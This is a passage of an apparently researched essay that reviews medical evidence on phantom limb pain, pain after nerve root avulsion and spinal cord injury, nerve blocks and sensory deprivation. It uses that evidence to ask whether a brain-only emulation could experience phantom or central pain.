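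### Later trials of blocks and ganglion treatments

*Ambulatory continuous peripheral nerve blocks to treat postamputation phantom limb pain* (Ilfeld, Khatibi and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger trial, with 144 arm and leg amputees. Everyone first received lidocaine around the nerves of the affected limb. Median phantom pain fell from 5 out of 10 to 0 within 20 minutes. This stage had no comparison group, so some of the fall could have been a placebo effect.

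The patients then went home with pumps that delivered either the anaesthetic ropivacaine or saline for six days, and neither they nor the staff knew which. According to *Immediate Effects of a Continuous Peripheral Nerve Block* (2021), by the same team, median phantom pain on the first day was 0 with ropivacaine and 3.3 with saline. This is the best controlled evidence that phantom pain depends on signals from the limb. Numbness may have revealed the treatment to some patients, although only 27 of the 71 on ropivacaine guessed correctly when asked at four weeks.

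In the same trial, average pain at four weeks, three weeks after the pumps had stopped, was 3.0 in the ropivacaine group and 4.5 in the saline group. One interpretation is that the spinal cord and brain become less sensitive when the drug temporarily blocks the barrage of nerve signals. But the two groups differed little between days 7 and 21, which makes a steady after-effect less convincing, and little benefit seemed to remain after a year.

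If the ganglia are the main generator of the pain, it is unclear why these limb blocks worked, because the anaesthetic was injected farther from the spinal cord than the ganglia are. Neuromas may matter more than Vaso and colleagues think. Alternatively, some of the drug may have reached the ganglia through the blood. Even a little might be enough, since Vaso and colleagues estimate that silencing a ganglion takes about a ten-thousandth of the concentration needed to block a nerve, and Ilfeld's leg amputees received 800 milligrams of lidocaine at the start. But a drug in the bloodstream also reaches the brain, so this explanation would make the trial weaker evidence about where the pain starts.

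A smaller Danish trial supports the same conclusion. It compared lidocaine and saline nerve blocks in a randomised, double-blind design, and its entry on the trial site Veeva lists a sample of 12 amputees. Aarhus University (2019) announced that the lidocaine block could reduce phantom pain.

Treating only the stump has been less successful. *Botulinum Toxin for Neuropathic Pain* describes a pilot trial in which 14 amputees received injections of either botulinum toxin or lidocaine with a steroid into the painful parts of their stumps. Both treatments eased stump pain for six months, but neither changed phantom pain. This is consistent with phantom pain arising further up the nerve, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on it.

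Controlled evidence on longer-lasting ganglion treatments is lacking. *Targeted Interventional Therapies for the Management of Postamputation Pain* describes eight patients with electrical stimulators beside their ganglia. Their pain fell by 52% on average, but the relief faded in three. Imani, Gharaei and Rezvani (2012), in *Pulsed Radiofrequency of Lumbar Dorsal Root Ganglion for Chronic Postamputation Phantom Pain*, treated the ganglia of two patients with pulses of radio-frequency current and reported that their pain fell by 40% and 30%. Neither series had a placebo group. Even a reliable benefit from a stimulator wouldn't prove that the ganglion generates the pain, because the stimulator also sends signals into the spinal cord and could relieve pain by changing activity there.

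There are also few trials of blocks. *Systematic review of the effectiveness of local anaesthetics* started with 357 publications and found only one study of phantom pain that met its criteria, the trial by Ilfeld and colleagues. Tundra Space's *Improving Postamputation Functioning by Decreasing Phantom Limb Pain and Opioid Use* lists a further trial with 203 participants and a completion date of November 2026. It tests whether a dense block around the time of amputation can prevent phantom pain from developing.

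### Does the cortex reorganise?

The cortical theory began with experiments in which researchers amputated a monkey's finger or cut the sensory nerves from its arm. The deprived part of the somatosensory cortex then responded to touch elsewhere on the body. When the cortex lost signals from a whole arm, its hand area responded to touch on the lower face. Makin and Flor, leading researchers from opposite sides of the dispute, note in their joint review *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (2020) that these new responses were considerably weaker than those in the face's own area.

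In 1995 Flor and her colleagues connected this with pain. They touched the lips of arm amputees and located the response in the brain by measuring its magnetic fields. The closer the response was to the missing hand's area, the worse the person's phantom pain. Several later studies found the same relationship. In unpublished data from ten amputees that Makin and Flor present, the distance between the lip and thumb responses had a strong negative correlation with pain (−0.79), so shorter distances went with more pain.

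According to Makin and Flor, the lip area shifts an average of 8 millimetres towards the hand area. The two areas are normally about 63 millimetres apart on the map, so the lip area does not come close to occupying the hand area.

Tamar Makin's group studied the hand area directly by asking amputees to move their phantom hands in a brain scanner. Amputees can tell moving a phantom hand apart from imagining a movement, and moving it makes muscles in the stump contract. The people with the worst pain had the most hand activity in the hand area, though they would be expected to have the least if the lips had taken it over. Kikkert and colleagues repeated the study with 27 arm amputees, 11 of whom had been in the original.

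The correlation between phantom pain and activity in the missing hand's cortex was 0.49 in the whole group, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in pain, and 0.54 in the 16 new participants. Lip movements didn't produce more activity in the hand area than they did in people with two hands, and lip activity there had no significant relationship with pain. The last result needs some caution because the measure of lip activity was unreliable, which makes any relationship with pain harder to detect. When Kikkert and colleagues compared the 11 repeat participants' scans across the two studies, the measure of hand activity was consistent but the measure of lip activity was not.

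The two groups also measured different things. Flor's group mostly touched people's lips and looked for the centre of the response, while Makin's group asked people to move and averaged the activity across the hand area. A small shift and a well-preserved hand map can coexist. Neither correlation shows what causes what. Kikkert and colleagues tentatively suggest that firing from the damaged nerves causes both the pain and the extra hand activity, and Vaso and colleagues propose much the same explanation for Flor's result.

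Makin and Flor agree that it is unsettled whether changes in the cortex cause phantom pain or result from it. They describe one experiment that altered the cortex directly by passing a weak current through the scalp over the missing hand's cortical area. Pain fell most in the people whose phantom hand activity fell most, so the cortex may be able to increase or reduce phantom pain even if the pain starts elsewhere.

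All of these studies compared different people after their amputations. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) followed the same people through the operation. Over seven years, the researchers recruited 18 people due to lose a hand or arm, and three completed the study. Each of the three had two scans before the amputation and scans at three and six months afterwards. One also had a scan at a year and a half and another at five years. During the scans, participants tapped each finger, or tried to tap each phantom finger, and pursed their lips.

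The hand maps hardly changed. At six months, the pattern of activity for each phantom finger correlated with the pattern for the real finger at between 0.68 and 0.91. A program trained on the earlier scans to identify finger movements still identified phantom finger movements at better than chance in every later scan, though less accurately in the person with the five-year scan. There was no sign that the lip area had spread into the hand area. Twenty-six people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps.

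Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University in Germany, raised two objections to the study in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, The Transmitter's report on it (Askham, 2025). First, all three participants had limb problems serious enough to need amputation, so their cortex might have changed before the first scan. Second, attempts to move a phantom hand activate the map from within the brain, so the study can't show whether the map of touch has changed. Makin replied that pursing the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, and the lip map had not shifted.

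Makin's reply addresses the claim that the lips take over the hand map, but it doesn't fully answer Godde, because the map could look stable during movement and still respond differently to touch. Responses to touch do seem to change. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, brushing the face with a cotton swab caused sensations in the phantom hand in 42.1% of arm amputees, although not always in those with phantom pain. Both sides accept that losing a limb can unmask existing weak connections, but they disagree about whether to call this reorganisation. Godde's point about earlier changes is also reasonable, though the three patients' hand activity before surgery was normal compared with that of healthy volunteers, and all three could still move their fingers.

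*Pandora's Box*, a later comment on the study, criticized it for not discussing whether the participants had phantoms. All three reported vivid ones. But three people are too few to show how the map relates to pain, so the study is evidence against large-scale takeover and only indirect evidence about what causes phantom pain.

### What a brain-only emulation would leave out

For most of the leg amputees in the block studies, the pain seems to have depended on firing in injured nerves and ganglia. An emulation of the brain alone would lack those nerves and ganglia, so its position would be closer to that of Vaso's patients during the spinal block, when their phantoms disappeared, than to that of an amputee in pain.

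That comparison covers only a short time and part of the body. The longest pain-free period was 12 days, in one of three patients who received repeated lidocaine through a catheter near the ganglion. An emulation might run for years without input from any part of the body, so slow changes in the brain could matter much more.

An emulation could still feel a phantom limb if something activated the right circuits. Schone and colleagues attribute the stable hand map to signals from within the brain, such as movement commands, which an emulation would also have. They also cite experiments in which electrically stimulating the cortex or the remaining nerves made amputees feel the missing limb. An emulation that tried to move its hand might therefore feel the hand move, possibly without pain.

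The software at the boundary could also produce a phantom by accident. A programmer might fill the silent input fibres with random activity to imitate the background signals from a resting body. The emulated brain couldn't tell that these signals didn't come from a foot. Vaso and colleagues think that whether an amputee's phantom hurts depends largely on which types of sensory neuron are firing. If the random activity included the pathways that carry pain signals, it might act like an amputee's damaged nerve and make the phantom hurt.

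An emulation of someone who already had phantom pain is less reassuring, because although it would leave out the injured nerve, it would copy whatever changes years of pain had made in the brain. The quick relief in people who had lost limbs a decade or more earlier suggests that those changes don't usually sustain the pain by themselves. But nerve and ganglion firing can't explain all pain in limbs disconnected from the brain, because some people have severe pain in an arm after an accident tears its nerve roots out of the spinal cord.

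## Pain after spinal cord injury and torn nerve roots

If an arm hurts after an accident has torn out every nerve root that served it, the pain must start in the spinal cord or the brain, because firing in the ganglia can no longer reach the cord. This makes such injuries a more worrying precedent for emulations than most phantom limb pain. Pain after a spinal cord injury can be even more worrying, because the break is closer to where a brain emulation would end.

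### Torn nerve roots

Five spinal nerves supply the arm through a network called the brachial plexus. If a road accident forces the head and shoulder apart, the plexus stretches, and a strong enough pull tears the nerves' fine rootlets out of the surface of the spinal cord. Surgeons call this an avulsion.

*Dorsal Root Entry Zone Lesioning for Brachial Plexus Avulsion Injuries* (Chalil, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 90% of people with the injury have pain, and that about a fifth of those eventually have an operation because of it. They usually describe a constant crushing or burning with electric shocks on top, and the pain tends to be worse when more roots have torn. Chalil and colleagues also treated seven patients, whose pain averaged 7.9 out of 10 and had been present since the accident. Two had already had a limb amputated because of the pain, but were still in severe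 pain afterwards.

Surgeons have had more success by destroying the dorsal root entry zone, the strip of cord where the roots used to enter, along with the outer layers of the dorsal horn beneath it. In Chalil's version, the surgeon inserts an electrode, heats the tissue to 75°C for 15 to 20 seconds, and repeats this about every millimetre along the damaged stretch. Chalil's team also pooled data on 692 patients from 31 earlier papers. A year after surgery, 82% of them had lost more than half their pain. About 11% had new weakness or poor coordination, and a similar share had new numbness or tingling, though some of these problems were temporary.

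The success rate is probably an overestimate. None of the 31 papers was a randomised trial, and seven of the ten that reported a 100% success rate had fewer than ten patients. One of the larger series, with 55 patients, had a success rate of only 53%. The relief can also fade. *Dorsal root entry zone lesion* (Ferraresi, Basso and colleagues, 2020) reports a 74% success rate for the largest series but says that the benefit is lost over time. *Modified dorsal root entry zone lesioning for pain relief* (Takai and Taniguchi, 2020) also describes residual pain and declining relief.

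Even when treated with great caution, the results suggest that in many of these patients, the pain depends on the damaged dorsal horn. Chalil and colleagues describe neurons there firing in a way that resembles epilepsy after the roots are torn. One of their patients had been in pain for 38 years, and his pain score fell from 7 to 1.5 after the operation. If his brain had learned to produce the pain by itself, an operation on the cord shouldn't have helped so much. Another patient's score fell only from 9 to 7. His remaining pain could have come from the brain, or from a part of the cord that the surgeon missed.

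A brain-only emulation would leave out the dorsal horn but include its equivalent in the brainstem, a group of neurons that receives pain signals from the face. If the emulation stopped at the nerves of the head and nothing replaced their signals, those neurons would lose their input much as the dorsal horn does in an avulsion, though without the tearing. Pain might therefore be more likely in the face than in the hands.

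### Rats that attack a numb leg

Cutting the dorsal roots that serve a rat's leg removes the leg's sensory input but leaves the motor nerves intact. Some rats then scratch and bite the numb leg, and may chew off their toes, which researchers call autotomy. In 1979 Lombard, Nashold and Albe-Fessard proposed autotomy as a possible model of chronic pain.

Rodin and Kruger (1984) suggested that the rat may just be grooming a leg it can't feel, and so doesn't stop when its teeth break the skin. Children born unable to feel pain also bite their fingers and tongues, so self-injury doesn't require pain.

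In much of the later work, researchers cut the sciatic nerve instead of the roots. *Macrophage Activation in the Dorsal Root Ganglion in Rats Developing Autotomy* reports autotomy rates as high as 40% to 80% in rats after this injury and treats the behaviour as a reliable proxy for neuropathic pain.

Numbness alone doesn't seem to be enough to make animals injure themselves. In *PEG-Fusion Repair After Peripheral Nerve Injuries Enhances Behavioral Recovery and Reduces Self-Mutilation*, none of 20 Lewis-strain rats injured themselves after the same nerve injuries that led other rats to do so. In *Role of JNK isoforms in the development of neuropathic pain*, normal mice bit the numb foot, but mice that lacked either of two forms of JNK, an enzyme that helps cells respond to stress, never did. Repeated doses of a drug that blocks the enzyme also prevented the biting.

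All these animals had presumably lost about the same amount of feeling, which counts against Rodin and Kruger's explanation. But rats of different strains may groom themselves differently, and a missing enzyme could change an animal's behaviour in many ways. A cut sciatic nerve also grows a neuroma, to which most studies attribute the autotomy. These experiments are reasonable evidence that nerve injury hurts rats, but they provide little evidence about whether a rat with cut roots is in pain.

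### Pain after spinal cord injury

People with spinal cord injuries can have both ordinary aches, often in overused shoulders, and neuropathic pain, which comes from damage to the nervous system itself. Doctors classify neuropathic pain by dermatome, the strip of skin that sends its signals to one segment of the cord. *The Impact of Activity-Based Interventions on Neuropathic Pain* defines at-level pain as pain in the dermatome at the level of the injury or in the three dermatomes below it. Below-level pain is further down, for instance in the feet of someone with a broken neck.

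At-level pain often feels like a tight, burning band around the body. In his textbook *Spinal Cord Injuries*, the neurologist Ludwig Guttmann describes patients who can hardly bear the pressure of bedclothes on the painful area. This pain can come from damaged nerve roots as well as from the cord, and *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* notes that doctors often find it hard to tell which is the source. Below-level pain must arise in the central nervous system, so it is more relevant to an emulation.

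Roughly half of people with a spinal cord injury have neuropathic pain. Burke, Fullen and colleagues (2017), in *Neuropathic pain prevalence following spinal cord injury*, pooled 17 studies of 2,529 people and found a rate of 53%, with 19% for pain at the level of the injury and 27% for pain below it. Hunt, Moman and colleagues, in *Prevalence of chronic pain after spinal cord injury*, found a rate of 58% across 13 studies, but they had low confidence in the figure because the individual studies ranged from 34% to 83%.

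In two cohorts, roughly half of people had pain after spinal cord injury. *Long-term outcome and predictors of neurological recovery in cervical spinal cord injury* reports pain in 47% of people with neck injuries. Fond, Arellano and colleagues (2026), in *Acute injury characteristics predict chronic neuropathic pain development after spinal cord injury*, found neuropathic pain in 36 of 61 patients (59%) six to twelve months after injury. Their analysis included fewer than half of the people enrolled at their San Francisco hospital, and people in pain may have been more willing to stay in touch, which would make the 59% figure too high. Fond and colleagues also cite a 2012 study in which 17% of people with this pain rated their quality of life as "worse than death".

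At-level pain usually starts soon after the injury and below-level pain months later, according to *The gut-brain axis and beyond*. Most cases begin within a year, but some take up to five. Studies disagree about how many start early. In *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury*, 88.5% of people with neuropathic pain had developed it after the first three months. But *Tissue bridges predict neuropathic pain emergence after spinal cord injury* (Pfyffer, Vallotton and colleagues, 2020) examined 44 patients about a month after injury, and 25 already had neuropathic pain. Six more developed it within the year. Pfyffer's figures are probably more reliable for early pain, because the people in the vitamin D study had been injured an average of six years earlier and may have misremembered when the pain began.

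The cases in which pain began late are a reason for caution about emulations, because an emulation whose connections could change might also be comfortable for weeks and then develop pain.

### Phantom bodies

Phantoms are common after a spinal cord injury, even though the limbs are still there. In Moore, Stern and colleagues' *Referred phantom sensations and cortical reorganization after spinal cord injury in humans*, nine of 12 people with chest-level injuries reported them. Guttmann notes that they often begin immediately. Patients may feel that their legs have been blown off or have swollen to twice their size. He adds that the phantoms are rarely the main complaint and may gradually fade, except when the injury is to the bundle of nerve roots below the end of the cord.

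For *Phantom sensations in people with complete spinal cord lesions*, Drysdale, Shem and colleagues (2009) interviewed eight people who had no feeling or movement below the injury on a standard examination. One woman always felt as if she were sitting, even when lying flat in bed. A man who had broken his neck diving into a swimming pool usually felt his toes curl when he tried to move them, though he knew they were still. Others had to look at their legs, or ask someone else to look, to be sure where their legs were. Drysdale and colleagues chose people who had such sensations, so the interviews can't show how common the sensations are.

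The diver's experience suggests that a movement command can produce a feeling of movement without any feedback from the limb, but this doesn't happen in everyone. *Motor Cortex Stimulation for Pain Relief* describes Siddall and McClelland's series of 103 patients. Nine had illusions of movement, such as swinging legs, but those with phantom limbs could not move them at will.

Phantom movement can be unpleasant. Scientific American's *Phantom Limbs* describes paraplegics who feel their legs pedaling continuously, causing painful fatigue, while their real legs lie motionless. An emulation could be in a similar position if its motor circuits kept sending commands and it received no feedback that its legs were at rest.

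### Pain when the cord is completely severed

An injury is called "complete" when an examiner finds no feeling or movement in the parts of the body served by the lowest segments of the cord, but some fibres may still cross the damage. In *Sensory perception in complete spinal cord injury* (2004), 24 people with complete injuries received painful or repeated stimuli below the injury, and half of them vaguely felt something. Pain after a clinically complete injury therefore doesn't prove that the brain can produce pain without signals from below the injury.

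In *Phantom body pain in paraplegics* (1978), Melzack and the neurosurgeon John Loeser described people who felt severe pain below a complete break in the spinal cord. In some of them, surgeons had also removed a length of the cord, which should have cut any remaining fibres, but the pain persisted or came back. A chain of sympathetic nerves runs beside the spine and could in theory carry signals around the break, but Melzack and Loeser argued that these nerves couldn't explain the pain. They proposed that groups of neurons above the break, in the cord and the brain, start firing in abnormal patterns when they lose their normal input.

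These cases are some of the strongest evidence that the central nervous system can generate pain felt in a part of the body that is no longer connected to it. But they are few and unusual, and they don't show whether the pain was generated in the brain or in the surviving cord above the break. That difference is crucial for a brain-only emulation, which would not include the cord.

Anaesthetising the cord above the injury should help to show whether the pain comes from the cord or the brain, because pain that continued under a complete block would probably come from the brain. Loubser and Donovan (1991) injected lidocaine and a placebo into the spinal fluid of 21 people with chronic pain after cord injury. Thirteen reported some relief from lidocaine and four from the placebo, but the relief was often partial. This suggests that the cord contributes to the pain in many patients. The cases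 in which lidocaine gave no relief are harder to interpret, because scar tissue can stop the drug from reaching the cord above the injury.

Surgical results suggest something similar. Ferraresi and colleagues found that destroying the entry zone often relieved pain from torn roots but did not resolve pain from spinal cord injury. Friedman and Nashold (1986) had better results, mainly in people whose pain began at the level of the injury, and much less success with diffuse pain below it. At-level pain may therefore come from the cord near the injury, while at least some below-level pain comes from higher in the nervous system. But surgery could also fail because the surgeon destroyed the wrong part of the cord.

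### How the pain could arise

The simplest explanation is that neurons just above the injury become overactive. Losing some of their usual input may make them more excitable, and they can still send signals to the brain because they are above the break. In 1968 Loeser and colleagues recorded abnormal, rapid firing in the damaged cord of a paraplegic. Overactivity explains at-level pain well, but it is less clear why firing near the waist would cause pain in the feet, unless it also activates neurons in the thalamus that used to serve the legs.

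Overactivity could also result from a loss of inhibition. An injury can kill the small neurons in the dorsal horn that suppress pain signals, or cut the brainstem fibres that activate those neurons. The surviving cells may then respond to a light touch as if it were painful, or fire with no stimulus.

Craig (1998) proposed a more specific loss of inhibition, in the brain instead of the cord. Under this hypothesis, signals of harmless coolness normally suppress a part of the pain system that responds to damaging cold. When an injury interrupts these signals, that part is no longer suppressed and the person feels burning. This would explain why so many people with central pain describe it as burning. If the hypothesis is right, an emulation given touch but not temperature signals could lack the signal most important for preventing this pain.

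The pain may also come from spinothalamic fibres that survive the injury. These fibres carry pain and temperature signals up the cord. *Tonic Cold Pain Temporal Summation and Translesional Cold Pressor Test-Induced Pronociception* notes that most people with neuropathic pain after a clinically complete injury have some working spinothalamic fibres. Inflammation may make the surviving neurons fire spontaneously, and the brain would attribute that firing to the part of the body they used to serve.

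Pfyffer's scans of "tissue bridges", the strips of intact cord beside the damage, offer some support for this. At one month, the bridges at the front of the cord, where some of the spinothalamic fibres run, averaged 1.6 millimetres in patients with neuropathic pain and 0.6 in the others. Wider bridges also predicted worse pain at a year, though a model using bridge width explained only about 13% of the variation. If lost input were the whole cause, people with less surviving tissue should have had more pain.

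Overactive neurons near the injury, inhibition lost in the dorsal horn and misfiring spinothalamic fibres would all place the source of the pain in the cord. Craig's hypothesis would place it in the brain, which an emulation would include. So would another explanation, abnormal bursting in the thalamus. The proposed sequence is as follows:

1. A thalamic neuron loses the excitatory signals that used to reach it from the body.
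2. The voltage across its membrane becomes more negative.
3. At this voltage, a type of calcium channel that was previously inactive becomes ready to open.
4. A small input then opens the channels, calcium enters, and the neuron fires a rapid burst of impulses.
5. The voltage falls again and the cycle repeats, sending bursts to the cortex that the person may feel as pain.

In the 1980s the neurosurgeon Frederick Lenz and his colleagues recorded such bursts during operations on people with pain after spinal cord injury. The bursting neurons were in areas of the thalamus that had served the numb parts of the body. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues (1999) found about as much bursting in pain-free patients having surgery for movement disorders. Thalamic neurons also burst normally during deep sleep. Bursting may contribute to pain in some people, but bursting alone isn't enough to cause it.

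An emulation would reproduce this mechanism only if it modelled the calcium channels, or something that behaved like them. A simpler model that treated each neuron as a switch would leave it out, so in this case a more accurate emulation could be more likely to suffer.

### Injury or lost input?

Everyone with a completely severed spinal cord has lost all the signals that used to cross the break, but many have no pain, so the loss alone is not enough to cause it. Of the 24 people with complete injuries in the 2004 sensory study, 13 had no neuropathic pain, although the researchers may have chosen them to provide a comparison.

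So far, doctors can predict only moderately well who will develop the pain. Fond and colleagues built a model from four measurements taken in hospital soon after the injury: the number of injuries elsewhere in the body, their overall severity, leg strength, and the ability to feel a pinprick. In repeated tests on patients left out of the fitting, the model scored 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fond and colleagues think multiple injuries play a crucial role. If so, the pain probably doesn't depend only on how much sensation a person has lost. But the study had only 61 patients, so the model needs testing elsewhere.

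Spontaneous pain also seems to be associated with referred sensations, which are phantom sensations produced by touching another part of the body. *Referred sensations and neuropathic pain following spinal cord injury* (2010) compared 48 people with complete injuries, 24 with neuropathic pain and 24 without. Touching or pricking the skin produced a sensation elsewhere in seven of the people with pain and in none of the others. The referred sensation was usually painless, but it was in the same area as the person's pain. Changes in the brain or cord that only some people undergo could cause both. In two of Moore's patients, the place touched and the place where they felt it were far apart on the body map as well as on the body, so a takeover by neighbouring areas doesn't explain their referred sensations.

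Most obviously, an emulation would avoid physical damage. A crushed cord bleeds, its dying cells release chemicals that excite or poison their neighbours, and immune cells move in. Torn roots damage the dorsal horn as they come out. *Success with dorsal root entry zone lesioning* (Lopez and Sdrulla, 2021) reports that injuries on the cord side of the ganglion hurt more than injuries further out, and this damage may be why. But an injury on the cord side also removes more of the cord's input, since the ganglion can no longer send anything, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of damage from the effect of lost input.

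Inflammation isn't a complete explanation either. *The relationship between changes in inflammation and locomotor function in sensory phenotypes* (Avonts, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that inflammation after a cord injury did not differ between animals that had become more sensitive to touch or heat and those that had become less sensitive. But all the animals had injured cords, so inflammation could still be necessary for the pain even if it doesn't determine which animals get it.

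The evidence best fits a combination of causes, in which lost input makes central neurons more excitable and damage or misfiring fibres trigger pain in some people. An emulation would lose the input without the bleeding and scarring, so it should be at lower risk than a person with a severed spinal cord. How much lower depends on the effect of lost input alone, which is easier to see in people who lose sensation without injury to their nerves or spinal cord.

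## Loss of sensation without nerve injury

Many people have lost all feeling in a healthy arm or leg for a few hours because an anaesthetist numbed it for surgery. A local anaesthetic stops a nerve from conducting without cutting it, so a nerve block is close to what an emulation would experience if nobody simulated its arm. Other cases include people who have lived for decades without touch or position sense, volunteers who have spent days with almost nothing to see or hear, and children in whom surgeons have disconnected a piece of cortex from the rest of the brain.

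### Phantoms in numbed limbs

People with healthy arms can feel a phantom arm soon after an anesthetic numbs the real one. *Phantom Limbs and the Body Schema* (Bromage and Melzack, 1974) describes 110 arm blocks in surgical patients and volunteers. Once the arm was fully numb, 10 to 30 minutes after the injection, 86% felt a phantom arm when they closed their eyes. Melzack (1990) gave a figure of about 95%, from experiments he and Bromage published in 1973. Leg phantoms were less common, occurring in five of nine people after a spinal block and five of 50 after an epidural, an injection just outside the membrane around the spinal cord.

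The phantom arm was typically half bent and seemed to hover above the body, although patients lay flat with their arms straight by their sides. Phantom legs were typically bent at the hip and knee, with the knees apart. An experimenter could move the real arm without changing the phantom's position. During a block of Bromage's own left arm that spared some feeling in the hand, the hand seemed to float a foot above his hip when it was actually above and behind his head. When people looked at the numb arm, the phantom usually jumped into it. It stayed where it was in 16 patients, all of whom had particularly complete blocks.

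Bromage and Melzack concluded that the brain has a standard resting posture, which might be inherited or the average of a lifetime's movements. *Clinical perception of phantom limb sensation in patients with brachial plexus block* (2002) studied 81 patients and reached a different conclusion, because many of them felt the arm where it had been before the injection. That trial used injections in the armpit, which leave feeling in the shoulder joint, so the two results may not conflict. Either way, the posture comes from the brain rather than the numb limb, so an emulation of an adult would presumably have it too.

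Pain is much rarer. Pettersen, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring phantom phenomena following brachial plexus block in intact limbs*, questioned 14 hand or arm surgery patients four times over about six hours from the block. Thirteen had phantoms, which most often felt tingling, heavy or warm. One person felt fingers floating free of the hand, and another felt the hand about 30 centimetres beyond the wrist. Nobody found these distortions painful or even uncomfortable.

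One of the 14 had phantom pain, a stabbing in the thumb that lasted about ten minutes and scored 4 out of 10. That is 7%, compared with an average of 78% in the studies of recent amputees that Pettersen and colleagues reviewed. With so few people, the true rate after a block could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third, but even a third is far below 78%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the amputee studies covered days or weeks, and 11 of the 14 surgical patients had also received a sedative.

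Pettersen and colleagues think the difference is that a block leaves the nerve intact, while a cut nerve swells, sprouts and fires on its own. They add that phantom pain is less common after injuries to the spinal cord, the brachial plexus or the brain, which can spare the nerves in the limb. Torn nerve roots fit this pattern poorly, since most people who have them are in pain. But the explanation fits nerve blocks well and is consistent with the relief they give many amputees.

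The study is also some evidence against the theory that phantom pain comes from a mismatch between movement commands and feedback. Soon after surgery, six of the 14 people felt the phantom hand stuck in place when they tried to move it. This was a clear mismatch, but it didn't hurt. The one person who had pain wasn't trying to move at the time. A mismatch that lasts for months might still be harmful.

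Everyday anaesthetic practice is further evidence that blocking sensation from the lower half of the body does not cause pain straight away. Spinal blocks are routine for caesarean births and hip operations, yet painful phantom legs are not a well-known complication.

Blocks produce phantoms in people with healthy limbs, but in Vaso's leg amputees a spinal block made existing phantoms disappear. This may be partly because leg blocks produce few phantoms in anyone. An amputee's phantom may also depend on the damaged nerve's firing, while a healthy person's may depend on the brain's expectation of a limb that was there minutes ago. Neither explanation is well tested, so it's hard to predict whether a bodiless emulation would feel phantom limbs, though the results of arm blocks make this quite likely at first.

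### A painful exception

*An Unusual Case of Painful Phantom-Limb Sensations During Regional Anesthesia* (Paqueron, Lauwick and colleagues, 2004) describes a 29-year-old woman who had an operation on her left big toe. Afterwards, a catheter behind her knee delivered a weak anaesthetic. Six hours later she felt that her foot was missing, and she had a clenching pain where it should have been, although the wound didn't hurt. When her doctors stopped the drug, the phantom and its pain disappeared within two and a half hours and the wound began to hurt. The phantom sensations returned when they restarted the drug and went away again once they removed the catheter.

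This is only one patient, but the sequence of events makes it very likely that the drug caused the pain. The block was partial, as she could still feel touch and the position of her foot and had lost only some of her sense of heat and pinpricks. That fits Craig's hypothesis that losing temperature signals can release pain. Another possible explanation is that a weakly blocked nerve garbles the signals from a fresh wound.

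A crude simulated body could cause an emulation similar discomfort. A programmer who supplied touch and joint position but left out temperature, perhaps because it seemed unimportant, would reproduce something like this woman's partial block. The emulation might be more comfortable with no signals from the arm at all.

### When the block wears off

Phantoms from nerve blocks in the arm often fade as feeling returns, according to *The Homuncular Jigsaw*, a review of phantom sensations after blocks and plexus injuries, but some last longer. *Phantom Sensations Following Brachial Plexus Nerve Block* (Russell and Tsao, 2018) describes a 54-year-old woman whose fingers felt frozen in a stack after surgery on her thumb joint. The feeling began almost as soon as she had the block and continued for about 69 hours after it wore off. Her hand also tingled and felt heavy. In her case, a few hours without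 input had effects that lasted for days, so restoring an emulation's missing signals might not end its phantom sensations immediately.

### Decades without touch or position sense

Nerve blocks wear off too soon to show what happens when sensory input is lost permanently. The best long-term evidence comes from a few people who have lost their large sensory fibres, which carry touch and the sense of joint position, but kept the smaller fibres that carry pain and temperature.

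In 1971, Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old butcher in Jersey, fell ill with a fever. The illness destroyed the large sensory fibres below his neck, probably through an attack by his own immune system. His motor nerves still worked, so he wasn't paralysed, but he couldn't tell where his limbs were without looking, and when he tried to move them they went to the wrong place. He taught himself to move by watching each limb and planning every action. It took him more than a year to walk again, and he falls if the lights go out while he is standing.

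GL, a Canadian patient, lost the same kinds of sensation from her lower face down when she was about 30. Her loss includes the neck, so unlike Waterman, she lacks a normal sense of her head's position. She can control her arms by watching them, but she uses a wheelchair to get around.

Strictly speaking, both people have nerve damage. But their affected fibres died, and dead fibres can't fire on their own as an amputee's damaged nerve can, so both people are a better comparison for an emulation than most people with nerve injuries.

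The neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole, who has worked with Waterman for many years, describes Waterman's early fear and despair in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991). The title refers to the constant concentration he needs for ordinary movement. Much of his distress seems to have come from being helpless and not knowing why, and it eased as he regained control. People evidently differ in how well they adapt. Another patient who lost her position sense, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Christina, continued to feel that her body was dead or not her own even after she had learned to get around.

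Phantom limbs and the burning pain of spinal cord injury are not prominent in the main accounts of Waterman and GL. This is only weak evidence that they don't have these symptoms, because most of the research on them is about movement. If they are largely free of such pain, losing touch and position sense for decades isn't enough to cause it. But they still feel heat, cold, pain and tired muscles, and their other bodily signals are intact, so their cases can't show what would happen if all bodily signals stopped. They also still have bodies that they can see.

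An emulation with a visible virtual body but no sense of joint position would be in much the same situation as Waterman. It would probably be clumsy and exhausted for a long time, and it could control its limbs only while watching them. If its vision were also slow or blurred, even watching them might not work.

### Sensory deprivation

In the early 1950s, Donald Hebb's group at McGill University in Montreal ran the most famous experiments on loss of sensory input. An article in The Conversation says that most of the students who took part gave up after two or three days because they could no longer think coherently and were seeing and hearing things. It uses the experiments to argue that an uploaded mind would need an artificial body to stay sane.

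Hebb's colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. They paid male students $20 a day, a generous wage at the time, to lie on a bed around the clock, with breaks for meals and the toilet. The students wore translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that kept them from feeling objects. A foam pillow and the hum of machinery masked other sounds. At first the students slept a lot. Later they became restless and irritable and had trouble concentrating. Many hallucinated, seeing anything from dots and patterns to whole scenes. One saw squirrels marching across a snowfield with sacks over their shoulders. Some had strange feelings about their bodies, and one said his mind was like a ball of cotton wool floating above him.

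The experiments are good evidence that monotony can distort thinking and perception, but they are a poor model of a missing body. The students could still feel the bed, their breathing and their own stiffness, and they received plenty of light and noise, but without variety. Pain was not their main complaint, and some of what they disliked may have been lying still for days in cuffs.

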